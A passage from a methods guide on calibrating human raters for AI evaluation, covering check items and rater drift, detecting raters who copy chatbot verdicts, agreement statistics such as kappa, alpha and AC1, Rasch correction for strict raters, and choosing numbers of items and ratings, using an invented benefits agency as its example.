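Bi and colleagues let their raters begin the main ratings once agreement on the five trial items exceeded a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 "across all dimensions". Raters who agreed too little with the group first received more feedback. In the main ratings, alpha was 0.84 for the logic of the explanations but only 0.30 for visual consistency and 0.32 for diagram layout, although the training had particularly emphasised these two visual criteria.

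The trial may have missed the problem because five explanations are too few to estimate agreement on any one criterion. The wording of the threshold also suggests that the team may have calculated one figure for all seven criteria, in which case strong agreement on some could have hidden weak agreement on others. The seven alphas from the main ratings average 0.61, so even those ratings would have passed a threshold of 0.60 for the average. Bi and colleagues conclude that the two visual criteria need further refinement. With a separate threshold for each criterion and more trial items, they might have reached that conclusion before collecting 4,200 judgements.

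Five items are also too few to tell a good rater from a weak one. Suppose a good officer gives the reference answer to the deadline question for 95% of replies, a weak one does so for 70%, and the pass mark is four out of five. The good officer passes 98% of the time, but the weak one also passes 53% of the time. The fifth step uses 20 replies because, with a pass mark of 17, the good officer still passes 98% of the time and the weak one only 11%.

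The calculation assumes that all replies are equally difficult. A candidate could score 17 out of 20 by answering "yes" every time if 17 of the replies state the right deadline, so the agency makes half of the replies fail on each factual question and requires officers to do well on both the passing and the failing replies. An officer who fails a second set of 20 does not rate that criterion but can still rate others.

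Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass by chance. A weak officer with an 11% chance of passing each attempt has about a 30% chance of passing at least once in three tries, even if she learns nothing between them. The agency therefore allows one retest and reports how many officers needed it. If most did, the rubric or the training is a more likely cause than the officers themselves.

### Check items and rater drift

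An officer who qualifies may become careless a few days later, so the agency mixes check items into the main work to detect this. Check items are replies that have reference judgements but look like any others. Each officer rates about 100 replies from the test set and 20 check items, ten of which omit the deadline. The agency tells officers that some replies are checks but not which ones, and it leaves the check items out of the pass rate.

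An officer who overlooks 6% of missing deadlines, the rate in the planted-error test, would miss two or more of the ten about 12% of the time. One who overlooks 20% would do so 62% of the time. Two misses are therefore a good reason to look at an officer's recent work, but poor grounds for dismissing her. Among six officers with the 6% rate, the chance that at least one will miss two or more is roughly even.

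Check items have to test the judgement that matters. Many online surveys include an instruction such as "choose 'no' for this question", which catches people who click without reading. An officer who reads every word but has begun to accept a month in place of a date will pass that check. A check item that will catch her error is a reply that says "claim by the end of March" when the deadline is 14 March.

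A lasting change of this kind is called rater drift. Fatigue or habit can cause it. One annotator in the antithesis study became harsher between batches. Vail and colleagues tried to prevent drift with weekly calibration. The evidence from clinical examinations gives little guidance on how often to recalibrate raters, because none of the 20 studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed looked at refresher training. Two of them found that the benefits of the initial training lasted a month, and another found no benefit after two months.

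Weekly meetings can keep raters in agreement while the whole group drifts. If the officers talk every Friday, they may all come to accept the month alone without their agreement falling. Only a comparison with fixed reference judgements would reveal the change. The agency spreads its check items evenly over the weeks and plots the results over time for each officer and for the group. The officers discuss only practice replies at the meetings, because two officers who have talked about a reply from the test set can no longer rate it independently.

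Retraining an officer who has drifted corrects only her future ratings, so the agency also has another officer rate the replies she has handled since her ratings of the check items were last acceptable. Some officers are consistently stricter than others without drifting. Analysts can correct for such differences statistically, so the agency does not need to retrain an officer merely because she is strict on close calls.

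### Raters who hand the work to a model

A rater can also paste the question and the reply into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Crowd workers are the most tempted, because working faster raises their hourly pay, but a busy official may do it too. The team then mistakes a model's judgement for a human one. If several raters use the same model, they will agree with one another and repeat its mistakes.

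Those mistakes could favour the system under test. Bi and colleagues had two models, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and GPT-5, score the same explanations for 20 problems. GPT-5's explanations ranked last among five models when Gemini scored them (61.2%) and first when GPT-5 did (81.8%). If raters secretly consulted the model behind the benefits chatbot, the chatbot's replies might receive a similar advantage.

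An ordinary agreement threshold may not detect raters who secretly use a model to produce their scores. Fong and colleagues had a GPT-5 model rate transcripts of the lessons that their human raters had watched on video. Across all ten qualities in the rubric, the model's scores agreed with the raters' averaged scores at a weighted kappa of 0.681, above the minimum of 0.60 used in earlier studies with the same rubric. A rater who had submitted the model's scores would therefore have met that standard. Agreement on single qualities was much poorer, with a correlation of only 0.03 for how productively the teacher used lesson time. The overall figure can be high because both the model and the raters score some qualities, such as the absence of hostility, much higher than others.

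The same data suggest a better check, which is to watch for sudden changes in a rater's scores. For absence of hostility, the human average was the top score of 7 in 63 of 71 lessons, while the model gave a 6 to 51 lessons and a 7 to only six. If a human rater's scores suddenly moved from 7 to 6, they would closely resemble the model's.

The agency can build check items on this principle. It runs several popular chatbots on its reference replies and keeps five replies on which the chatbots all give the same wrong answer. Suppose an honest officer has a 10% chance of giving that answer on any one of the five, and an officer who copies from a chatbot has an 80% chance. The honest officer would match the chatbots on at least four of the five less than 0.05% of the time, and the copier about 74% of the time. This calculation assumes that an officer's mistakes are independent. An officer who has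 misunderstood a rule may make the same mistake as the chatbots on all five, so the agency picks replies that involve different rules. It also has to repeat the selection whenever the chatbots change.

Logs from the rating page contain further clues, such as copied text, long absences from the page, or the same rating time for short and long replies. Each can have an innocent explanation. An officer may leave the page to look up a regulation, and someone writing in a second language may use a model to tidy a comment on her own verdict. The agency therefore asks the rater before excluding anything, and it writes the exclusion rule into the specification beforehand.

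This kind of check doesn't work for clarity, which is a matter of taste and so has no wrong answer to copy. For clarity ratings, the agency invites some of its claimants to rate replies in a supervised room without phones. If people were assigned at random to work there or at home, and the two groups rate the same replies clearly differently, then the setting affects the ratings. The difference could come from undisclosed use of AI at home or from better concentration in a quiet room.

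### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration can't supply knowledge or evidence that a rater lacks. Fong and colleagues gave their AI rater the manual and four rounds of practice, with the human raters' scores and notes as feedback. Its scores for how teachers organised the classroom still had almost no relation to the human scores, probably because it read transcripts, which leave out movement, gestures and facial expressions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were also weak for some qualities that depend mainly on what the teacher says. The same limit applies to people. An officer who doesn't know that a rule has an exception for seasonal workers will learn about it from practice replies only if one of them involves a seasonal worker.

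Training can also spread a trainer's mistake. Suppose the agency's trainer wrongly believes that the eight weeks run from the end of the notice period rather than from the last day at work. All six officers learn this, agree perfectly and pass every check item, because the reference judgements contain the same mistake. The practice ratings that officers made before the discussion offer the best chance of catching it. If five of the six gave the same answer and it differs from the reference, the trainer should recheck the reference before correcting the officers. A welfare adviser who has not attended the training also reviews the reference judgements.

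A reference judgement may also be only one of several reasonable views. Vail and colleagues asked a senior clinician with 13 years' experience of reviewing ratings to re-rate the interviews with the largest discrepancies. The original human ratings differed from the senior clinician's by a total of 26 points, and the AI system's by 22. They suggest that the system could correct outlying human ratings. That is possible, but the gap is small, and with a single expert it is hard to tell an error from a difference of opinion between two trained clinicians. Ratings from two or three more experts would show whether experts agree on these interviews.

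Some researchers in medical education regard such differences between assessors as errors, while others think experts can legitimately differ, according to Edwards and colleagues. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees at work, advises training observers in common standards but says that their individual habits are not necessarily unhelpful. For example, an expert in patient-centred interviewing may pay close attention to how a trainee talks with a patient and neglect the rest of the visit. Training her to score like everyone else could make her ratings more reliable but weaken her attention to the conversation, which is what she observes best. It would be better to have her rate the interviewing and have others rate the rest of the visit.

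The agency calibrates its officers closely on the three factual questions, where a wrong answer can make someone lose a claim. To prepare claimants to rate clarity, it explains the five scale points with examples about an unrelated subject, renewing a library card, and then lets them judge for themselves. It doesn't ask them to discuss their ratings or adjust them towards a reference rating. Each claimant rates only 15 replies, because someone who has read a hundred explanations of the benefit no longer reads as a first-time claimant would.

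## Measuring agreement and correcting for strict or lenient raters

Calibration brings raters closer together, but some disagreement always remains. Two of the agency's six officers rate each reply, so the agency needs to know how much its results depend on which two. Agreement statistics partly measure this, but they are poor at detecting a consistently strict officer, so the agency also has to estimate how strict each officer is. The agency's figures in this section are also invented.

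### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if the raters don't read the items. For example, two raters who each passed 92% of replies at random would agree on about 85% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula as

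κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater had handed out her own mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two officers rate two batches of 100 replies and agree on 92 replies in each.

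| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the reply | 88 | 46 |
| Both fail it | 4 | 46 |
| Only the first officer passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second officer passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85.28% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.84 |

In the mostly good batch, each officer passes 92 replies and fails 8. By chance, both would pass a reply 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time and both would fail it 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time, so chance agreement is 85.28% and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.46. In the mixed batch, each officer passes half the replies, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

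Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For yes/no verdicts, *D*ₒ is the share of paired verdicts that differ, and *D*ₑ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool differ. The mostly good batch has 184 passes and 16 fails in its pool of 200 verdicts, so two random draws differ 2 × 184 × 16 / (200 × 199) = 14.8% of the time. The officers differed 8% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.148 = 0.46. Alpha for the mixed batch is 0.84.

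When two raters sort every item into unordered categories, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because kappa uses each rater's own pass rate while alpha pools the two rates and adjusts for small samples. James, however, describes them as mathematically equivalent in this case.

Alpha suits the agency better because it can handle six officers working in changing pairs, whereas kappa needs the same two raters throughout. Alpha can also count a 4 and a 5 for clarity as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as heavily as a gap of one.

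### When nearly every reply passes

Kappa is lower for the mostly good batch because there are few failures and the officers disagree about which replies they are. Each officer fails eight replies, but they agree on only four, so when one fails a reply, the other also fails it half the time. When one passes a reply, the other also passes it 96% of the time. In the mixed batch, the figure is 92% for both verdicts. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes an earlier proposal to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, which would show the agency that its officers agree much less often on failures than on passes in the mostly good batch.

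Low kappa despite high agreement is common enough to have a name, the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which uses language models to extract legal reasoning from court judgments, raters gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The second 0.00 presumably stands for "undefined", because with perfect agreement the formula gives 1, or zero divided by zero if every score was the same.

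Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is flawed. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objected that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as a guess. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that two raters may pass most items because they correctly recognise that most are good, and that kappa does not reflect this expertise. Gwet proposed another statistic, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no verdicts, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. AC1 is 0.91 for the mostly good batch and 0.84 for the mixed one, so it ranks the two batches in the opposite order to kappa.

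Kraemer and colleagues defended kappa, arguing that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items hardly differ. An example from Shankar and Bangdiwala supports them. Two raters both say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other ten, with each saying "no" to five. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. If "no" meant that a reply omitted the deadline, the raters would have reported ten omissions between them and agreed on none. An agency that saw only the AC1 value would think its officers could find missing deadlines. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, but its value of 0.895 would mislead the agency in the same way.

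A kappa of 0.46 does not prove that officers were careless. The safest course is to publish the four counts behind it, so readers can calculate whichever statistic they trust.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports that the scale labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". On this scale, the agency's officers would have moderate agreement on one batch and almost perfect agreement on the other, even though they disagreed eight times in each.

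A team can move up the scale without rating any better. If the agency added 42 obviously terrible replies to the mostly good batch and both officers failed all of them, kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.88, even though the officers would still disagree about the same eight replies.

Labels such as "substantial" mean even less when the sample is small. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three coders judged whether articles expressed uncertainty about economic policy, and each pair of coders shared 40 articles. One pair had a kappa of 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which runs from "slight" to "substantial". The pooled kappa for all three pairs was 0.74, which would have hidden the weak pair if the paper had not also reported percent agreement, kappa and AC1 for each pair.

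Cut-offs for one statistic also don't apply to another. James notes that medical researchers often want an intraclass correlation above 0.75 before they call reliability strong. But that coefficient has six common versions. Some measure the reliability of a single rater, and others measure the reliability of several raters' average, which is normally higher. A value of 0.78 reported without its version could therefore mean quite different things.

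A better cut-off depends on whether the disagreements could change the decision. In the mostly good batch, both officers passed 88 replies and split on eight, so the pass rate could be from 88% to 96%, depending on how the senior officer settles the splits. The chatbot needs a pass rate of 90% to open to the public, so those eight replies could decide the launch, and the agency should adjudicate them with great care. In the mixed batch, the eight splits could only move the pass rate between 46% and 54%, so the chatbot would go back to the developers however they were settled.

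### How severity reverses a ranking

Agreement statistics can also be higher when raters differ in strictness. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 items. When both raters say "yes" 60 times, kappa is 0.17. When one says "yes" 60 times and the other only 30 times, kappa rises to 0.26, because those two raters would agree less often by chance.

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to give lower scores than other raters for the same quality, and leniency is the opposite. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, deserve average scores of 4.0 and 4.3. A lenient rater adds 0.5 to every score and a strict rater subtracts 0.5. If the lenient rater happens to score 80% of A's replies and 20% of B's, and the strict rater scores the rest, A will average about 4.3 and B about 4.0, which reverses their correct order.

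- A's average becomes 4.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.3.
- B's average becomes 4.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.0.

Chatbot A ranks above chatbot B even though it is worse. With these numbers, this happens whenever the lenient rater scores more than 65% of A's replies and the strict rater scores more than 65% of B's. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. The correlation between the raters would not reveal the problem, because they rank the replies identically and always differ by exactly one point.

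The simplest remedy is to allocate the work well. If each rater scores half of each chatbot's replies, the additions and subtractions cancel and the averages return to 4.0 and 4.3. Random allocation roughly achieves this, so the agency's specification requires it. But allocation can go wrong when officers fall ill, and even a good allocation doesn't correct the score of an individual reply that happened to go to two strict officers.

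An evaluator can estimate the gap between a lenient and a strict rater by having both score some of the same replies. Subtracting that gap from all of the lenient rater's scores corrects too much near the ends of the scale. She can't give a perfect reply more than 5 out of 5, so the gap is smaller for very good replies.

### The many-facet Rasch model, term by term

The many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by working with odds instead of points. It comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark essays more strictly than others. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) recommends it for ratings of AI outputs.

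Take a yes/no question. If an officer has an 80% chance of passing a reply, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Such log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so adding to them or subtracting from them never produces an impossible probability. The simplest model gives each reply a quality, θ, and each rater a severity, ρ:

log-odds of a pass = θ − ρ

Better replies are more likely to pass, and stricter raters are less likely to pass them. But some criteria are harder to meet than others. Replies may usually get the eligibility rules right and often leave out a document. The model therefore subtracts a difficulty, δ, for each criterion:

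log-odds of a pass = θ − δ − ρ

For a reply with θ = 2 and a criterion with δ = 0.5, an officer of average severity (ρ = 0) has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance, of passing the reply. An officer with ρ = 1 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance. For an excellent reply with θ = 5, the two officers have a 99% and a 97% chance of passing it. The same difference in severity matters a lot for borderline replies and hardly at all for obvious ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the probability of a pass could not reproduce its effect.

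A graded scale needs one more term, because a rater on a five-point scale has four steps to climb. Each step *k* has a threshold, τₖ, which describes how hard it is to give score *k* rather than the score below it. The full model is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

where *P*ₖ is the probability that this rater gives this reply the score *k* on this criterion. Suppose the four thresholds on the clarity scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If θ − δ − ρ equals 1, the expected score is 3.9. For a rater one unit stricter it equals 0, and the expected score falls to 3.0.

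Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let each rater have her own thresholds, which captures centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale. They measure it by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, since the further apart her thresholds are, the less likely she is to give extreme scores. For a reply in the middle of the scale, doubling the four thresholds above raises the chance of a 3 from 40% to 56%. Centrality makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are, and its opposite, extremity, exaggerates the differences.

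A computer program finds the values of all these terms that best fit the ratings, but the results depend on strong assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent and all criteria as equally good at telling strong work from weak. Most such models also keep each rater's severity constant, although a rater may tire, or judge an item more harshly because the one before it was excellent. Their extended model has terms for these effects. But each extra term takes more data to estimate, and the agency has only three yes/no answers per officer for each reply.

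### The overlap that the model needs

The model can separate strict raters from bad replies only if raters overlap in the replies they rate. Suppose officers 1 and 2 rate half the replies and pass 95% of them, while officers 3 and 4 rate the other half and pass 85%. The second half may be worse, or officers 3 and 4 may be stricter. The model fits both explanations equally well because the verdicts depend only on the difference θ − ρ. Adding 1 to the severity of officers 3 and 4 and to the quality of every reply they rate leaves every probability unchanged.

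Officers' severity can be compared using replies that more than one of them rated. Two officers don't have to share replies directly, as long as a chain of shared replies connects them. For example, if officers 2 and 3 both rate the same 20 replies, the difference in their severity on those replies links officer 2's pair to officer 3's. The agency's design is better because every officer shares replies with every other officer. Six officers form 15 pairs, and with random allocation each pair rates about 20 of the 300 replies together.

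Linking thousands of raters takes more planning. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 crowd workers label 50,070 social media comments. Each worker received 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set that ran from supportive to genocidal speech. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four different workers. This design linked all the workers in one network and ensured that none saw only mild or only extreme comments.

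Overlap shows only how strict officers are relative to one another. If every officer became stricter by the same amount, the model's estimate of reply quality would fall, so analysts usually set the average severity to zero. That is enough to compare two chatbots, but the agency's decision depends on an absolute pass rate. It therefore still needs its check items, whose reference judgements stay the same when the officers become stricter or more lenient.

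### A ranking that changed after correction

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to an older dataset from OpenAI's research on training models to summarise text with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, which produced 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. One source was human writers, and another copied the first three sentences of the article.

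Two or more raters scored 371 of the summaries. Quadratic weighted kappa on these ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s. For accuracy, raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

By raw average score, the T5 model ranked first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on news summaries, then one trained with human feedback. After correction for severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback led the ranking, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored the new top model were strict, and one of them, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

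Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept and want a larger study with more rating questions to confirm it. Their scale has only four questions, and many of the centrality estimates rest on few ratings. They tried to fit one model to all 19 sources, but the data could not support it, so they fitted a separate model for each.

The separate models are a serious weakness, because each can have its own zero point and the ranking compares scores across them. It is also unclear why rater severity should have favoured some systems so strongly, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, and a strict rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved a human-feedback model from third place to second, so correcting for raters can't explain the whole change. There was also no independent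 standard to show which ranking was right.

The evidence about individual raters is stronger. The model identified Raters 4, 10 and 12 as strict across most of the systems, and their raw scores also look different from their colleagues' when plotted. An agency could use the model to decide whose ratings to examine and perhaps whom to retrain. If it also wants to correct its results, it should put the method in the specification beforehand and publish both the raw and the corrected figures.

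### Error to remove or information to keep

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat severity as an error that distorts the scores. Kennedy and colleagues use the same term in the same equation but call it the rater's "perspective". In their view, each rater needs to interpret the questions consistently, but raters need not agree with each other. Two people with very different severities should give different answers about the same comment. They add that raters who agree may share a bias.

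The agency's specification already treats disagreement about facts as error to be settled and disagreement about clarity as information to be kept. An average clarity score of 3 may mean that every claimant found the reply passable, or that half followed it easily and half couldn't follow it. James recommends reporting the spread of labels alongside the agreement statistic, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites the view that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal because language is so varied.

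The Rasch model records each rater's perspective but then removes it from the score, which describes how a comment would look to a rater of average severity. This could make the clarity ratings misleading. Suppose a claimant reads poorly and gives almost every reply a 2. The model would treat her as a severe rater and adjust her scores upwards, even though the agency wants to know about her difficulty. If the agency corrects anyone for severity, it should correct its officers and not the claimants.

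A single number per rater also misses disagreement about particular kinds of item. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments from the hate-speech dataset and placed the models on the scale set by the human raters. Higher scores on this scale mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human. The researchers then added a term for the group that each comment was about. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Every model was quicker than predicted to flag comments about Muslims, and most were slower to flag comments about gay people.

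The models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions, but they were also similarly ready to flag comments, so their high agreement would not have revealed this tendency either. On whether a comment called for violence, their alpha was 0.76, but the thresholds of the five-point scale were out of order. This means that at least one answer option was never the most likely choice for any comment, so the scale effectively had fewer than five points.

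Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that it matters who sets the scale. When they built a scale from the models' ratings alone, it put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92), but it placed the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further out. Their evidence comes from one mostly English dataset, which each model rated once. Who sets the scale also matters when the raters are human, because "average severity" in the original dataset means the average of crowd workers in the United States in 2019, and people elsewhere might put zero in a different place.

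### What researchers report

In her Hindustan Times column, Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers, more than half of which did not report agreement. She doesn't name the analysis, but her figures match those of Mei and colleagues, who found that 46% of papers reported agreement.

That share covers only papers on long generated texts, so it doesn't describe AI evaluation in general. It also includes papers that used only one rater and had no agreement to report. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement. Mei and colleagues also note that an agreement figure may be unnecessary when raters settle every item by discussion.

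Earlier surveys found that an even smaller share of papers reported agreement. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries (27%) did. Reporting may have improved since, but the surveys covered different kinds of paper.

Mei and colleagues give two different sets of agreement figures for the same study, which shows how easily such reporting goes wrong. Their account of the method gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes/no questions, and kappas of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. Their sample passage, offered as a template for other researchers, gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes/no questions, and kappas of only 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions. The two sets may come from different calculations, but a reader can't tell which to use. Both are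 based on just five papers.

The agency can avoid this by publishing one table with a row for each factual question. Each row gives the four counts for pairs of officers before adjudication, alpha with its confidence interval, and how many splits the senior officer decided each way. For the clarity ratings, the agency publishes how many claimants gave each score from 1 to 5. It also releases the individual ratings with the officers' names replaced by codes, so that anyone who suspects that a strict pair of officers caused the chatbot's poor result can fit the model and check.

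## Deciding how many items and how many raters

The agency plans to collect 600 ratings by having two officers rate each of 300 replies. For the same effort, it could have one officer rate each of 600 replies, or ten people rate each of 60. With *N* items and *K* ratings per item, the budget is *N* × *K* ratings, and the best split depends on which result has to be precise. The agency's figures are again invented.

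### What more items and more ratings buy

An average score varies by chance for two reasons. The sample may contain unusually easy questions, and the people who rated a reply may have liked it more than others would. If a different person gives every rating, the variance of the average is

σ²ᵢ / *N* + σ²ᵣ / (*NK*)

where σ²ᵢ is the variance between items and σ²ᵣ is the variance between ratings of the same item. More items shrink both terms, while more ratings per item shrink only the second.

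Suppose that for the agency's clarity scores, σ²ᵢ is 0.3 and σ²ᵣ is 0.7. The table divides 600 ratings in three ways.

| Replies | Ratings per reply | Variance from replies | Variance from ratings | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 0.041 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.047 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 0.079 |

The variance from ratings depends only on the total number of ratings, so concentrating them on fewer replies doesn't reduce it and increases the variance from sampling replies. For an overall average, one rating per item is best if adding items takes no extra work. But often somebody has to remove personal details from each question before raters see it. If preparing an item takes *c* times as much work as rating it once, the best number of ratings per item, *K*, is about √(*c*σ²ᵣ/σ²ᵢ). With these variances and *c* = 2, that is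 roughly two ratings per reply.

### How reliable one item's score is

Developers who want to know which replies are unclear need a trustworthy score for each reply, and more replies don't help with that. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

ρₖ = *k*ρ₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between items. In the clarity example it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30.

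*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) calculated a ρ₁ of 0.39 for a public collection of drawings that people had rated for creativity. A typical drawing had eight ratings, so the reliability of their average is 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 0.84. Five ratings would be enough for a target of 0.75, since four would give 0.72 and five would give 0.76. Reaching 0.90 would take 15 ratings.

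Each further rating adds less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured this in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, using three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. Knowing one person's label made it easier to predict another's. A second label helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so extra ratings don't remove errors that raters share. Like kappa, ρ₁ is lower when the items hardly differ.

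### Using a pilot to set the number of ratings

PainterBench tests how creatively language models can turn a starting shape into a drawing. It had 3,000 drawings to rate, including 300 by people, and had to set *K*, the number of ratings per drawing, before paying anyone. It aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75 in each drawing's average rating, which requires 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ ratings, rounded up, where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rating.

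The team piloted the full rating procedure on 30 drawings. This gave a ρ₁ of 0.33 for creativity, which would require seven ratings per drawing. But an estimate from 30 drawings is rough, so they used the lower end of its uncertainty range, 0.21, which required 12. The same calculation for recognisability gave eight. Each rater answered both questions, so the team collected 12 ratings per drawing for both.

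This caution was justified, because Krippendorff's alpha for single creativity ratings fell from 0.31 in the pilot to 0.25 in the main data. The average of 12 ratings in the main data had a reliability of 0.80. Assuming a single-rater reliability of 0.25, seven ratings would have given only 0.70, below the target. The five extra ratings per drawing added 15,000 ratings per question.

Pilot estimates are just as rough when people choose between two systems. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends about 2.63/δ² judgements for a roughly 90% chance of detecting the difference, where δ is how far the better system's win rate lies above 50%. In the paper's example, one system wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so δ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgements. But the 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 69%. A true win rate of 69% would require only about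 73 judgements, while at 50% there would be no difference to detect. A team could instead set δ to the smallest difference that would change its decision.

### Why two studies give opposite advice

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the smallest budget that reliably shows one model to be better than another when people disagree about the right answer. Their simulator draws each item's answer probabilities from a distribution fitted to real ratings, so 70% of people might call one comment toxic and 40% another. Simulated people and model A then each give *K* answers per item with those probabilities. Model B's probabilities include random noise, which makes B worse by design. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times and checks whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce, at the usual 5% level.

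The researchers fitted the simulator to five sets of ratings, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language, and two questions about tweets on jobs. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 per item, and used four metrics. Accuracy measures how often the model's most common answer matches people's. Total variation and KL divergence are two measures of how far the model's whole split of answers is from people's. "Wins" counts the items on which one model's split is closer to people's than the other model's is.

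The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for two of the metrics, with the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Ratings data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
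| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and that smallest total almost always involved more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in their blog post about the study, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They also say that accuracy benefits more from extra items, which considerably limits that conclusion. For accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets.

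*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators rated each translation, which let the researchers simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

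They then measured how often two such studies agreed, counting a pair as stable if every significant difference between systems in the first study went in the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating on each of *n* documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for German compared with unrestricted allocation, because a strict rater then marks down every system.

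The studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues averaged scores over many documents to rank systems, and the variance formula favours many items for that purpose. Total variation compares the model with the full range of people's answers to each item, so it needs several answers per item. Suppose half of claimants find all of chatbot A's replies clear and the other half find none clear, while half of chatbot B's replies are clear to everyone and the other half to nobody. With one rating per reply, each from a different claimant, both chatbots score about 50%. Ten ratings per reply would show that claimants disagree about A's replies but not about B's.

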